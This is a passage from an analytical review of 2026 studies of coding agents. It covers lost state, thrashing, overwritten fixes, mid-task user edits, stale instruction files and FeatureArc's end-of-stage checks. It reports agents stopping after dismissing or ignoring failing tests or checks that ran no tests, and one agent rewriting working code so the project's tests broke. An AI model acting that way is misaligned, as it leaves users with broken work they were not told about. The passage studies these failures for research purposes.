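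A program assigns both subtype labels by comparing the agent's edits with the reference patch. It doesn't use the agent's thoughts, so the labels don't establish that the agent forgot what it had already done, even though both subtypes sound as if it did.

### How the program assigns a theme

The program calculates three numbers for each run:

- Deletion overlap is the share of the reference patch's deleted lines that also appear in the agent's edits to the same file.
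- Token overlap is the share of the words and symbols added by the reference patch that also appear in those edits.
- The edit count is the number of different text replacements the agent made in the files that needed the fix.

It then applies these rules in order and stops at the first one that fits:

1. The edit count is zero: execution gap.
2. Both overlaps are above 0.5: near-correct corrupted.
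3. Deletion overlap is above 0.5, and token overlap is above 0.2 but no higher than 0.5: wrong logic, a missing edge case or a wrong function call.
4. Deletion overlap is above 0.3 but no higher than 0.5: an incomplete fix or partial understanding.
5. The edit count is three or more: confused thrashing.
6. Anything else: a wrong branch point, a wrong function call or, by default, the wrong function in the file.

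Rule 2 doesn't check whether the agent corrupted anything. In the `skip_blank` example, the agent with the wrong fix changed the right line but wrote `any` instead of `all`. Its deletion overlap is 1, and its token overlap is close to 1 because only one word differs. The program would label this run "near-correct corrupted", although the agent made only one edit and never had a correct fix. The agents that compared each cell with an empty string would get the same label, whether they had forgotten how the library stores empty cells or had never looked.

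Kim and colleagues checked the 97 runs more strictly by comparing the agent's closest intermediate edit in each run with the reference patch, section by section. Five edits were identical apart from formatting, 25 were near matches, 66 matched only partly, and one was different. So the agent wrote the reference fix and then lost it in five runs, and plausibly did so in another 25. Some of the 66 partial matches may also have been valid fixes in a different form, but finding out would require running the tests on them.

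### django-11848: quotations that no longer match

The published example of confused thrashing is a GPT-5 run on a Django function that reads dates in web requests. Some of these dates have two-digit years, and the original code put years below 70 in the 2000s and all others in the 1900s. The reference patch instead assumes the current century, then moves the year back a century if it would be more than 50 years in the future. In 2026, for instance, "75" becomes 2075 and "80" becomes 1980.

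The agent made four attempts to edit the right file, `http.py`:

- At turn 22, it replaced the check for 70 with code that extracts the month and day.
- At turn 28, it reversed that change and restructured the year parsing around a new variable, but didn't add the comparison with the current year.
- At turn 34, it tried another replacement, and the tool returned an error because the quoted text was not in the file.
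- At turn 42, a replacement failed with the same error.

The final patch contains none of this work. It changes `serializer.py`, a file for database migrations that has nothing to do with dates in web requests.

Kim and colleagues attribute the two errors to the agent quoting text that its own edits had already changed. That would be lost state, and these errors are the best evidence for it in the three published cases. But the printed steps omit the text GPT-5 quoted at turns 34 and 42, so readers can't check whether it matches an earlier version of the file or whether the agent miscopied it.

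Lost state doesn't explain the whole failure. The edits at turns 22 and 28 went through, but neither was the right fix, so the agent had not destroyed a correct solution. It may not have understood the rule for choosing a century, or it may have been trying to apply the rule more precisely, because whether a date is more than 50 years away can depend on the month and day. An up-to-date record of the file's contents could have prevented the two errors, but the agent would still have needed to find the right fix.

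An agent can also recover after misquoting the code it wants to edit. *RealClawBench* (2026), a benchmark based on real sessions between developers and agents, describes a GPT-5.5 run that began with the same kind of error. The agent reread the file, found the actual code, rewrote its edit and passed all seven tests.

The unrelated final patch could reflect a changed objective or a mistaken belief that the migration code affected dates. The published steps skip from the error at turn 42 to the final patch, omitting the agent's reasoning that could show which explanation is right.

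Errors like these were rare for GPT-5. Of its 1,467 text replacements across the 500 tasks, 98.8% succeeded and about 18 failed, two of them in django-11848. Even if all 18 had occurred in the 37 GPT-5 runs labeled as coherence collapse, fewer than half of those runs could have included one. Most of them therefore lack the clearest evidence of lost state, although an agent can also act on outdated beliefs without causing an error. Qwen3-32B, by contrast, had about 600 failed replacements.

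### matplotlib-20859: half of a fix

The second case, also from GPT-5, is labeled "near-correct corrupted". Matplotlib, a plotting library, could not attach a legend to a `SubFigure`, a part of a larger figure. The legend code accepted a `Figure` as the parent, but a `SubFigure` is not a `Figure`. Both belong to a more general type, `FigureBase`. The reference patch replaces `Figure` with `FigureBase` in the import and the type check in `legend.py`.

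At turn 48, GPT-5 made the first change exactly as in the reference patch. At turn 70, it also changed the type check, but made the code use `parent.figure` where the reference patch uses `parent`. The final patch contains both edits and fails the tests.

The printed code suggests that the import change alone would not have been enough, although Kim and colleagues write that it would have been and that the agent broke a working fix by overcorrecting. After turn 48, the file no longer imported `Figure`, but the type check still used that name. Unless the file defined `Figure` somewhere else, Python would have raised an error when the check ran. The reference patch changes both lines, so the agent had to make a second edit, and its mistake was the extra `.figure`.

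This run looks more like a wrong fix than a right one that the agent later destroyed. The agent was still working on the issue at turn 70, so there is no sign that its objective had changed. Its replacement at that turn also succeeded, so it had quoted the current text of the type check correctly. It may have misunderstood what `parent.figure` refers to, and if it never checked, that was an unverified assumption. The only needless revision was adding `.figure`.

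### django-15277: a correct fix overwritten

The third case fits the label much better. Django's `CharField`, which stores text in a database, added a maximum-length check even when the developer had set no maximum. The reference patch adds the check only if a maximum exists.

At turn 34, an agent running on Qwen3-32B wrote a fix identical to the reference patch. Kim and colleagues ran the official tests on it, and it passed. Fourteen steps later, the agent tried to make the same fix again by replacing a larger block of code. The new version broke `CharField` because it left out the line that stores `db_collation`, a setting for how the database sorts and compares text.

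The submitted patch contains only `reproduce_error.py`, a script for triggering the bug. Kim and colleagues write that the source edits either cancelled out or broke the build. But a patch with no source changes doesn't contain the deletion of `db_collation` either. The file must have returned to its original version after the bad edit, and that reversion removed the fix for good. The agent may have noticed that `CharField` was broken and undone too much.

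It is hard to tell whether the agent made the second edit because it had forgotten the first. If the fix from turn 34 was still in place, the agent must have quoted it correctly for the second replacement to succeed, so it knew what the current code was. It could still have forgotten that this code already solved the problem. A thought such as "I still need to add the condition" would be evidence that it had. If the agent instead wrote that it wanted to tidy up its fix, then it remembered the fix and revised it needlessly.

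Agents often make needless changes when a bug is already fixed. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the reference patch to each repository and then gave agents the original issue. The correct response was to leave the code alone, but agents running on five recent models changed it in 35% to 65% of cases, not counting edits to tests, comments and documentation.

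Some of these agents never tried to reproduce the bug, so they may have assumed that it still existed. Others recognized that the code was already correct and edited it anyway. The wording of the task made a large difference. GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 60.5% of cases when it received only the issue, in 36.5% when the instructions told it to edit the code, and in 88.5% when the instructions told it to reproduce the bug and allowed it to make no change. The agents began with the fix already in place, so forgetting their own earlier work doesn't explain these differences. An agent that has written the fix itself may also tend to keep editing.

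### Thrashing and persistent wrong ideas

Confused thrashing accounts for almost three quarters of coherence collapse, and the rule for identifying it is the least specific about what went wrong. The edits in these runs usually shared little with the reference patch, but they could still have been consistent with each other.

In another version of the `skip_blank` bug, the agent blames the loop in `reader.py` that removes blank rows, although the cause is the function `is_blank` in the same file. It changes the loop's condition, and the test fails. It then changes the order of the checks, and then rewrites the loop. The agent remembers all three attempts and keeps the same goal, but it never gives up its wrong diagnosis. Its edits don't touch the faulty line, so its deletion overlap is zero, and with three replacements it counts as confused thrashing.

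In a close reading of four runs, *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) found that the step that decided the outcome was usually the one where the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis. In matplotlib-25960, for example, a search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong class, and its estimated chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to zero. Later edits based on such a diagnosis could look confused to someone who sees only the code.

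The edit count appears to include failed replacements. In django-11848, only two of the four replacements changed the file, and two would not have been enough for rule 5. An agent that misquotes a passage twice and then edits it successfully could therefore reach a count of three with one change to the code.

If many thrashing agents have a wrong diagnosis, a new plan should help them. *PAUSE* (2026) resumed failed runs from a point before the agent's first change to the source code, kept what the agent had learned up to then and gave it a new plan. This recovered 56 of 161 failed runs (34.8%). Resuming after 90% of the recorded actions did not give a significantly different result, so a long history did not clearly prevent the agents from recovering. The sample included failed runs of all kinds, not only thrashing ones, and some may have succeeded because they had another attempt.

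### Run length and forgetting

If coherence collapse came from agents losing track of a growing history, it should be more common in longer runs. To test this, Kim and colleagues compared the number of steps in each of the 914 runs with the run's label. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two quantities always rise together and 0 if one doesn't tend to rise or fall as the other rises.

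| Label | Correlation with run length | Share in the shortest quarter of runs | Share in the longest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence collapse | 0.32 | 21.7% | 63.7% |
| Confused thrashing | 0.34 | 10.5% | 52.9% |
| Near-correct corrupted | 0.001 | about 10–11% | about 10–11% |

The result for near-correct corrupted runs is evidence that overly long context is not the main reason agents spoil good fixes. An agent in a long run has more chances to forget its earlier work and more steps in which to damage it, yet the share is the same.

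Forgetting could still cause some of these failures. The median gap between the near-correct edit and the damage was only six steps, so the total length of the run is a poor measure of how much the agent had to remember at that point. The number of steps is also a poor measure of the amount of text, since the average shell command returned about 5,200 tokens in GPT-5's runs and about 300 in Qwen3-Coder-30B's. A model can also overlook something it saw only a few steps earlier.

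Combining seven models could also hide a link between run length and corruption. GPT-5 averaged 31 tool calls per task, while Qwen3-Coder-30B averaged 50. According to Kim and colleagues, the more capable models more often reach a correct fix before losing it. If these models also have shorter runs, corruption could become more common with length for each model and still show no correlation overall. The corruption label also adds noise because it includes agents that never had a correct fix.

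Confused thrashing correlates with longer runs, but the cause is unclear. Long runs might confuse agents, or runs might be long because agents keep trying. Kim and colleagues consider the second more likely but say their data can't settle it. Difficult tasks could also cause both. Part of the correlation follows from the definition, because thrashing requires three replacements and a very short run can't include many.

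A better test would take runs that had reached the same point, such as a second failed attempt, and give some of the agents a short summary of their work instead of the full history. If those agents recovered more often, the history's length would probably be part of the problem. Kim and colleagues suggest summaries as a remedy for thrashing but have not tested them.

### Agreement with a human reader

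To check the program's labels, a second author labeled 100 of the 914 runs without seeing those labels or the three numbers behind them. The two sets of labels matched on 77% of runs with the six main categories (Cohen's kappa 0.68) and on 83% with five broader ones (0.71). With three groups (coherence collapse, execution gap and everything else), they matched on 90% (0.80).

In all ten disagreements at the broadest level, the reader labeled the run coherence collapse and the program labeled it something else. If the 100 runs are typical, the reader's standard would raise the share of coherence collapse from about 40% to about 50%. Kim and colleagues conclude that their program understates the problem.

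As in the study of 150 issues, agreement between the reader and the program shows only that the definitions were clear enough to apply similarly. If an agent made three edits based on the same wrong diagnosis, both could label them thrashing.

The size of the category also depends on the cutoffs. When Kim and colleagues changed the overlap thresholds by 0.1 and the required number of edits by one, the share of coherence collapse ranged from 36% to 56%, though it was always the largest or second-largest theme. With the original cutoffs, semantic errors were slightly more common than coherence collapse for GPT-5 (34.2% against 33.3%) and GPT-5-mini (32.1% against 31.2%). Qwen3-32B had the highest share of coherence collapse, at 48.5%.

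On PolyBench, the program labelled 32.3% of 455 comparable failures as coherence collapse. Kim and colleagues call it the largest theme there too, but their table shows that semantic errors were more common, at 33.9%. Coherence collapse accounted for 42.1% of failures in JavaScript, 36.3% in Java, 32.1% in TypeScript and 26.4% in Python. The pattern is therefore not limited to Python or to the SWE-bench tasks. However, all the runs used SWE-agent, so the shares may differ in other scaffolds.

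### Saving a fix before the agent can break it

Kim and colleagues propose *edit checkpoints* as a remedy. The scaffold would test the code after each edit and, once a version passed, protect it from later changes. As a first check, they ran the official tests on the five intermediate edits that matched the reference patch, and all five passed.

This result was nearly certain in advance, because the reference patch passes its own tests. It confirms that these five agents had a correct solution and lost it. But Kim and colleagues didn't rerun any agent with checkpoints, so the study doesn't show how many tasks checkpoints would save or what harm they might do. They also tried to test the 25 near matches, but errors in reconstructing the patches made the results unusable. Even if all 30 edits were correct, saving them would prevent less than 2% of the labelled failures.

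A real checkpoint would also need a way to recognize a correct fix. In the simplest version that Kim and colleagues describe, the scaffold runs the fail-to-pass tests after every relevant edit, which could multiply the number of test runs by 10 to 40. But these tests don't exist for a new bug. Most of the existing tests pass before the agent changes anything, so a checkpoint based on them could protect a patch that doesn't fix the bug. It could also protect a partial fix and block the edit that would complete it.

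The scaffold would also have to decide what to save. *Returning to Development States* (2026) points out that a saved diff includes only files under version control, so it leaves out packages the agent installed, databases it filled and services it started. These omissions matter more when an agent needs to continue from an earlier point than when the scaffold only needs to keep a patch to submit.

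Later measurements confirm that agents sometimes break correct fixes. *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) saved the patch after every step and ran the official tests on each distinct version, without showing the agent the results. Passing these tests is much stronger evidence of a correct fix than overlap with a reference patch, because correct fixes that look different from the reference can also pass. The table shows what happened after the first correct patch.

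| Model and benchmark | Stayed correct | Broke, then correct again | Broke and ended unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Verified | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Multilingual | 82% | 10% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 84% | 11% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 61% | 31% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Verified | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B, Pro | 79% | 17% | 4% |

These are shares of the runs that reached a correct patch. Based on the solve rates Cim and colleagues report for Qwen3-Coder and Laguna, runs that lost a correct fix make up roughly 1% to 8% of those models' failures. The 6% that Kim and colleagues label "near-correct corrupted" is within this range, but their label also covers fixes that were never correct.

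In every setting, agents that broke a correct patch repaired it at least as often as they lost it for good, and usually more often. Most of the work after the first correct patch was harmless. In successful runs, agents spent 48% to 63% of their steps after that patch on verification and 15% to 29% on exploring the code. Further source edits made up 2% to 6% of these steps, except for Seed-OSS on Pro, where they made up 19%.

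Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, came closer to testing a practical checkpoint. Using about 6,000 recorded runs by eight open models, they calculated what would have happened if the scaffold had stopped a run or submitted an earlier patch, following rules based only on the results of tests the agent itself had run. These rules don't affect what the agent does before they are triggered, so the researchers could evaluate them without new runs.

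The rule most like a checkpoint lets the agent finish. Then, if the agent changed its patch after its tests passed and never saw them pass again, the scaffold submits the last version that passed. For Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, this raised the share of solved tasks by at most 0.4 percentage points. An earlier analysis found a gain of 1.3 points, but much of it came from a scoring error that recorded some final patches as empty. A similar error is worth ruling out in cases like django-15277, where the final patch has no source changes.

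Stopping the agent as soon as its tests passed cut costs by 24% to 31% but lowered the share of solved tasks by up to 3.9 percentage points. About 30% of the runs that passed the agent's tests still failed the hidden tests.

Whether it is better to stop depends on what the agent would have done next. Yang, Xue and colleagues examined a more cautious rule, which stops the agent when its tests have passed twice on the same patch. In SWE-agent, Qwen3.6-27B later changed its patch in 40% of the runs that this rule would have stopped. For every 100 patches it changed, it fixed about eight more than it broke, so stopping would have lowered the score by 2.8 points. In mini-SWE-agent, the same model changed its patch in only 10% of such runs, and stopping would have lowered the score by 0.3 points.

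DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the exception. For every 100 patches it changed after the tests had passed twice, it broke about 18 more than it repaired, and stopping then would have raised its share of solved tasks by 0.9 percentage points. Checkpoints would be most useful for an agent like this one. For agents whose later edits fix more patches than they break, a scaffold that protects the first passing version would also prevent useful repairs.

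## What agents do when the files change after they have read them

A failed replacement, like the two in django-11848, can show that an agent was wrong about a file, but a reader of the log still has to work out which version the agent had seen. Researchers can make this easier by changing a file after the agent has read it. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* with SWE-Touch, a framework in which a simulated user edits the repository while the agent is fixing the bug. They also found that users had made changes in 59% of the sessions in a collection of real coding work.

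### How the simulated user edits the code

The edits in SWE-Touch are small, plausible and wrong. Tan and colleagues prepare one for each task in three steps:

1. Three models attempt the task, and a program looks for lines that their runs have in common, preferring lines they edited to lines they only read.
2. A separate agent, running on GPT 5.5, receives these lines, the issue and the reference patch. It writes a nearby change that a confident but mistaken developer might make.
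3. A program runs the fail-to-pass tests on the edit alone, on the reference patch alone and on the two together. Only the reference patch alone may pass.

The third step prevents an agent from succeeding by writing the developers' fix and ignoring the user's edit. The combined test was not possible for 42 of the 192 edits because the reference patch no longer applied cleanly. The average edit changes seven lines.

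The framework waits until the agent reads or edits the chosen code, then applies the edit, so what the agent has just read is out of date. This happens up to three times per run. Each time, GPT-4o plays a user who sincerely believes the edit is right and sends the agent a message that reveals the change and presses the agent to keep it. The first message asks the agent to continue from the edit, the second claims that the user has already checked this code, and the third tells the agent to stop reverting the edit.

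### How far success falls

Nine models attempted 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent, three times with the user's edits and three times without them.

| Model | Solved, undisturbed | Solved, with user edits | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | -1.8 |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | -1.3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | -13.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% | -9.5 |
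| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% | -4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | -11.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | -4.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% | -6.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% | -16.5 |

Scores fell by an average of 7.7 points when files changed after the agents had read them. The two strongest models lost less than two points each, which is not much more than the variation between repeated runs. Among the other models, the score without file changes did not reliably predict the size of the drop. For example, MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3.7 Max scored about one point apart without the changes and almost eight points apart with them.

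Success rates also fell on longer tasks, by an average of 4.9 points on 25 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 3.4 points on 25 from DeepSWE, a benchmark of larger engineering jobs. On DeepSWE, several models solved almost no tasks even when the files did not change, so their scores had little room to fall.

Tan and colleagues also ran a control to test whether any outside change would disrupt the agents. The simulated user made a helpful edit, a small step towards the reference patch. Seven models lost an average of 0.1 points with the helpful edits and 7.2 points with the wrong ones, so the interruption itself seems harmless. This doesn't mean the agents noticed the helpful edits, because an agent that overlooks a correct change can still write a working fix around it.

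### What became of the edit in failed runs

Tan and colleagues examined 526 runs in which a model failed a task with the edits but had solved it without them. A model judge gave each run one label.

| Label | Definition | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retained user conflict | The user's change is still active in the final code and conflicts with the fix | 63.3% |
| Incorrect replacement | The agent removes or replaces the user's change, but its own code in that place is wrong | 13.9% |
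| Incomplete reconciliation | The agent makes a plausible correction but doesn't carry it through to connected callers, branches or files | 11.6% |
| Off-target implementation | The decisive defect is in code away from the user's change | 5.5% |
| Verification breakdown | No specific defect is evident, but the agent ignored a failure, relied on an irrelevant check or skipped a relevant one | 5.7% with the next two |
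| Other implementation failure | A concrete defect that fits none of the labels above | |
| Insufficient evidence | The log doesn't support any label | |

The judge is instructed to prefer any label that names a specific defect in the code, so a run with both a coding error and a skipped test gets the label for the coding error. The small share for verification breakdown therefore doesn't mean that agents usually tested their work well.

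Two separate calls to GPT 5.5 gave the same label for 93.9% of the runs, and a third call decided the rest. But two calls to the same model can make the same mistake, and Tan and colleagues report no comparison with human labels. Some of the failures may also be unrelated to the edits. Going by the majority of three runs, 215 combinations of model and task went from solved to unsolved, but 71 went from unsolved to solved.

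### Failing to notice an edit and handling it badly

The label "retained user conflict" describes the final code, so it covers both agents that don't know what the user changed and agents that read the new code and decide to keep it. Only the first group has an outdated belief, so the second group's mistake has another cause. The published logs include examples of both.

In django-11066, Django renames a record but saves it to the wrong database. The fix adds `using=db` to the line that saves the record. The user's edit adds a check above that line which makes the function stop early for every database except the default one, so the corrected line never runs for the others. Tan and colleagues print failed runs by four models that received this edit, and two of them show the contrast:

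- GLM 5.1 wrote the correct fix, printed the file and ran some tests. It never mentions the new check in the published steps. The printout came after the user's edit, so the check should have been in front of the model, but the log has no thought at that step. GLM 5.1 may have overlooked the check or considered it harmless.
- Qwen3-Coder-480B wrote that a condition on lines 26 and 27 "returns early". It had noticed the edit and still failed, so an outdated belief can't be the whole explanation.

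Claude Opus 4.8 made a different mistake in django-16569, where a set of web forms crashes under certain settings. The user's edit did not change the faulty line, but added a block below it that gives blank forms an unwanted "delete" field. Opus treated the user's messages as a prompt injection, meaning text that someone plants in a tool's output to redirect a model. It searched for the faulty line, found it unchanged and concluded that nobody had touched the code. It then wrote the same fix as the reference patch, but the final file also contained three copies of the user's block. Listing the whole function would have corrected Opus's outdated belief about the file. The mistake is closer to an unverified assumption than to forgetting, since Opus had checked only one line.

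In astropy-13236, by contrast, GPT 5.5 compared the file with the last saved version, described the user's addition correctly and kept it, following the instructions in the messages. The run failed because the hidden tests still checked for a fix to the original issue. Whether this was the agent's mistake is debatable, because a real user who insists on a change may want the agent to keep it.

Tan and colleagues separated the edit from the message for four models to find out how much depends on noticing the edit. The table shows the change in percentage points from an undisturbed run.

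| What the agent received | GPT 5.5 | GLM 5.1 | MiniMax M2.7 | Qwen 3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages only | -2.0 | +2.5 | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| Edits only | -1.0 | -4.0 | -9.5 | -2.5 |
| Edits and messages | -2.0 | -1.5 | -12.0 | -3.0 |

A message telling agents about the edit helped only GLM 5.1, though it should have helped more widely if most failures came from not noticing the edit. With one run per task, a one-point difference is only two tasks. The message also asks the agent to keep the edit, so pressure to obey may have offset the benefit of noticing. A neutral message, such as "I have just changed this function", would separate these two effects.

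Models that more often revised or removed the user's edit in their examined failures generally had a smaller drop in success (a rank correlation of 0.80 across the nine models). Opus did so in 79.3% of its examined failures, compared with 15.4% for MiniMax M2.5. Tan and colleagues suggest that models with low rates tend to defer to the user, though some may have missed the edit. An agent can also remove the edit without noticing it, by rewriting a whole function from the version it read earlier.

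### When the agent's own edits make its reading outdated

In an ordinary SWE-bench run, only the agent changes the repository, so only its own actions can make what it read earlier out of date. *StateTape* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a program that corrects the agent's context each time the agent changes the code.

In an invented example, an agent reads the function `load_config`, which reads a settings file using `read_json`. The agent then rewrites `load_config` to use a different file format, YAML, and to raise an error when a setting is missing. The old listing of `load_config` is now out of date. The listing of `read_json` is still accurate, but nothing calls that function any more. The agent has never read a third function, `start_server`, which calls `load_config` and must now handle the new error.

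StateTape deals with these three problems in different ways:

1. A *code graph* records every function, method and class in the repository, and which of them call which. The program updates the graph after each edit.
2. The *tape* is a log of what each edit changed. It flags every earlier record in the context that covers a changed function, including old test results. A function counts as changed if its text is different or if one of its calls now leads somewhere else. For example, a new import line can send a call to another function without altering the text around the call.
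3. The *manager*, a small language model, decides what to do with each flagged record. It can replace the record with the current code, remove it and leave a short note naming what changed, replace an old test result with a request to run the test again, or keep the record. It also removes material the task no longer needs and follows calls up to two steps away from the changed functions to find unread code for the next edit.

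In the example, the agent's next request would contain the new text of `load_config` instead of the old text. It would omit the listing of `read_json` and include `start_server` and the function that reads YAML. The tape works without a language model. It catches every outdated record as long as a function's meaning depends only on its own text and the functions it calls, so it can miss a change to a shared constant that belongs to no function.

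To measure the need for this, Yu and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 48 SWE-EVO tasks without such help. They examined the context at 403 points just before an edit. About 73% of the text was unnecessary for the rest of the task, and 72% of that was outdated, so outdated text made up roughly half of the context.

An old listing counts as outdated even when the current version appears later in the agent's context. The agent also made the changes itself, and its context contains those edits, so it did not necessarily have outdated beliefs about half of what it had read. The labels came from a model judge, and no person had yet checked them.

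### What a gain from maintained state says about causes

Yu and colleagues tested StateTape with six models. On average, it raised the share of solved tasks by 4.9 points on SWE-EVO, 3.3 points on SWE-bench Pro and 2.7 points on SlopCodeBench, in which an agent extends its own code over several stages. It had the best score in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark. But the individual gains are small. SWE-EVO has 48 tasks, so each model's gain there is only two or three tasks.

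The full system changes several things at once, so its gain can't be attributed to any one of them. Removing false listings would help an agent that relies on outdated information. Shortening the context might help any agent. Fetching unread code helps an agent that never had the information. The tests with Claude Sonnet 5 partly separate these effects. The last column is the average gain over the unmodified agent.

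| Setup | SWE-EVO | SlopCodeBench | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified agent | 41.7% | 9.2% | 63.5% | |
| Hide all tool output older than ten turns | 41.7% | 10.2% | 65.0% | 0.8 |
| Send the current contents of every file read so far | 45.8% | 11.2% | 63.5% | 2.0 |
| StateTape, tracking whole files instead of functions | 43.8% | 10.2% | 65.0% | 1.5 |
| StateTape, with a model guessing what is outdated | 43.8% | 10.7% | 65.4% | 1.8 |
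| StateTape, without the manager | 45.8% | 11.2% | 66.2% | 2.9 |
| Full StateTape | 47.9% | 12.8% | 68.4% | 4.9 |

The version without the manager corrects or removes outdated records but doesn't look for unread code, and it keeps about 60% of the gain. Hiding old output, which shortens the context without checking whether any of it is false, achieves much less. These results suggest that outdated text caused some of Sonnet 5's failures. It was probably a minor cause, since the version without the manager prevented only 2% to 7% of the unmodified agent's failures, depending on the benchmark.

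The results may differ for other models. On SWE-bench Pro, hiding old output raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 4.6 points and the full system raised it by 4.9, so nearly all of the benefit could have come from a shorter context.

Even the version without the manager can help for other reasons. An agent that knows a function has changed may still benefit from having its current text at hand, because it doesn't have to reopen the file. The tasks that StateTape turned from failures into successes would provide better evidence. If the unmodified agent's decisive mistake when it failed those tasks matched an outdated listing, maintaining the state probably fixed the cause.

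*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment on what information an agent needs when it makes an edit. The researchers built small tasks in which the correct change depends on random values stored in another file, then withheld some of these values. The agents failed on the parts that needed the missing values and completed the rest. When a value was supplied, the agents did equally well whether it was right next to the edit or at the far end of a 128,000-character context, so distance alone did not cause failures, at least for simple facts like these.

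Mohammadi and colleagues also found that, on SWE-bench Verified, how much related code an agent had read before an edit did not predict whether it would succeed. They think this is because the models already knew these popular repositories from training. If so, an agent can know what a function does without opening its file, and a log that doesn't show the agent opening the file is weaker evidence of an unverified assumption than it seems.

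### Answers that combine two versions of the code

Sometimes the false information comes from a tool. Many agents use search services that keep their own index of a repository, and parts of the index can be out of date after the files change. *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment* (Shi, 2026) uses a renamed function as its main example. The service returns the caller's new text together with an old record that the caller uses the function's previous name, so the result combines information from two versions of the repository and doesn't match either one.

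Shi proposes that every fact in one answer must come from the same revision of the repository. To follow this rule, a service could return the complete old version or the complete new one, make the agent wait, or report that no answer is available. In 150 trials with queries right after an edit, a service gave two faulty answers without the rule and none with it. In a separate test, two other tools each mixed old and new information in all 30 trials, although one was still waiting for a manual update of its index. Shi tested only projects in the language Go and did not measure whether agents solved more tasks.

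An agent that acts on such an answer is relying on what the tool has just reported, so it has not lost track of anything. But someone who sees only that the agent renamed a function and then used the old name could easily mistake the failure for lost state.

### Outdated instruction files

Documentation can also mislead an agent. Many projects have an instruction file, usually `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, that agents read at the start of every session. Developers often forget to update it when the code changes. In Mohammadi and colleagues' study, agents followed the written standard in all 39 trials where it conflicted with the existing code, even when the standard prescribed worse code.

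Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, examined whether agents notice when an instruction file conflicts with the code. They built 40 small Python projects in which the file and the code follow different conventions, such as `print` in one and a logging library in the other. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI then added a feature to each project. The agents followed the outdated file in about 90% of their choices.

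Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the documentation file and the existing code in 79 of 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway, so a false belief about the code can't explain its choices. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only two of 80 runs, but in 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file, which broke the project's own tests in 17 of them. When Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's general instructions saying that existing code takes precedence over documentation, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, so the agents had mostly been following the source they thought had priority.

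An outdated path or command is more likely to give an agent a false belief. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three outdated lines from real projects and had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fix bugs with each line left as it was, corrected or removed. One line gave a test command for a folder that had moved, and the agents used the old folder in 78 of 80 runs. Another gave an outdated location for new code, and the agents went there in 55 of 80 runs. The third named a file that none of the tasks required, and no agent looked for it.

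These are unverified assumptions, because the agents accepted a path from the instruction file without checking that it still existed. They rarely affected the outcome. The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, and when they went to an old path, they usually found the right one within a few steps. The test command caused the most trouble because its failure was easy to miss. The agents shortened the output with another command, which made the shell report success when no tests had run. In 19 of Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs with the outdated command, its first check of the fix ran no tests. No agent corrected the instruction file in any of the 732 runs, so the next session would begin with the same false path.

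## Failing tests, missing checks and early submission in FeatureArc

When an outdated instruction file misled Sonnet 5.5, its first check of a fix often ran no tests. An agent that stops after such a check submits untested work, perhaps without knowing it. Other agents see a test fail and submit anyway. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) recorded what agents checked before they stopped and how they explained failing tests.

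### Features that grow over several stages

FeatureArc is a benchmark of 73 tasks from 53 repositories in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go. In each task, an agent develops one feature over two to ten stages. In one task, the first stage adds a function that starts a run, the second adds a function that calls the first and waits for the result, and the third adds file uploads. For each stage, the agent receives a description of the required behavior and the names, signatures and error messages it needs to use. It works in one continuous session and builds on its own earlier code.

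After each stage, a hidden check called a *stage gate* runs fail-to-pass tests for the new behavior and pass-to-pass tests for the existing behavior. The agent never receives the result, and its code stays unchanged even if the stage failed. After the last stage, a *chain gate* tests the whole feature.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models, nine in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Together, the agents passed 62.7% of first stages but only 28.5% of whole features. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 83.6% of first stages and 49.3% of whole features.

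Early mistakes account for much of this drop. Agents passed the fail-to-pass tests in 70.2% of stages that followed a passed stage and in 22.6% of those that followed a failed one. In 94.9% of the stages after a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them.

### How an agent finishes

Three of the study's labels describe the end of a stage:

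- *Final check* is the most thorough check during the stage, such as running relevant or unrelated tests, trying out the behavior by hand or just building the code. It has separate values for stages in which the agent checked nothing or did nothing at all.
- *Last test result* is the outcome of the agent's final test command, which can be a pass, a failure, an unclear result or a run that found no tests. Stages without a test command have their own value.
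- *Stop reason* records whether the agent stopped after a successful check, without verification, after dismissing a failure, after ignoring a failure, or without having done any work.

Three models assigned the labels by majority vote. The first author labeled 180 stages without seeing the models' answers and agreed with them on the stop reason for 165. Wang and colleagues don't report how often each stop reason occurred, but they give the test results for each model.

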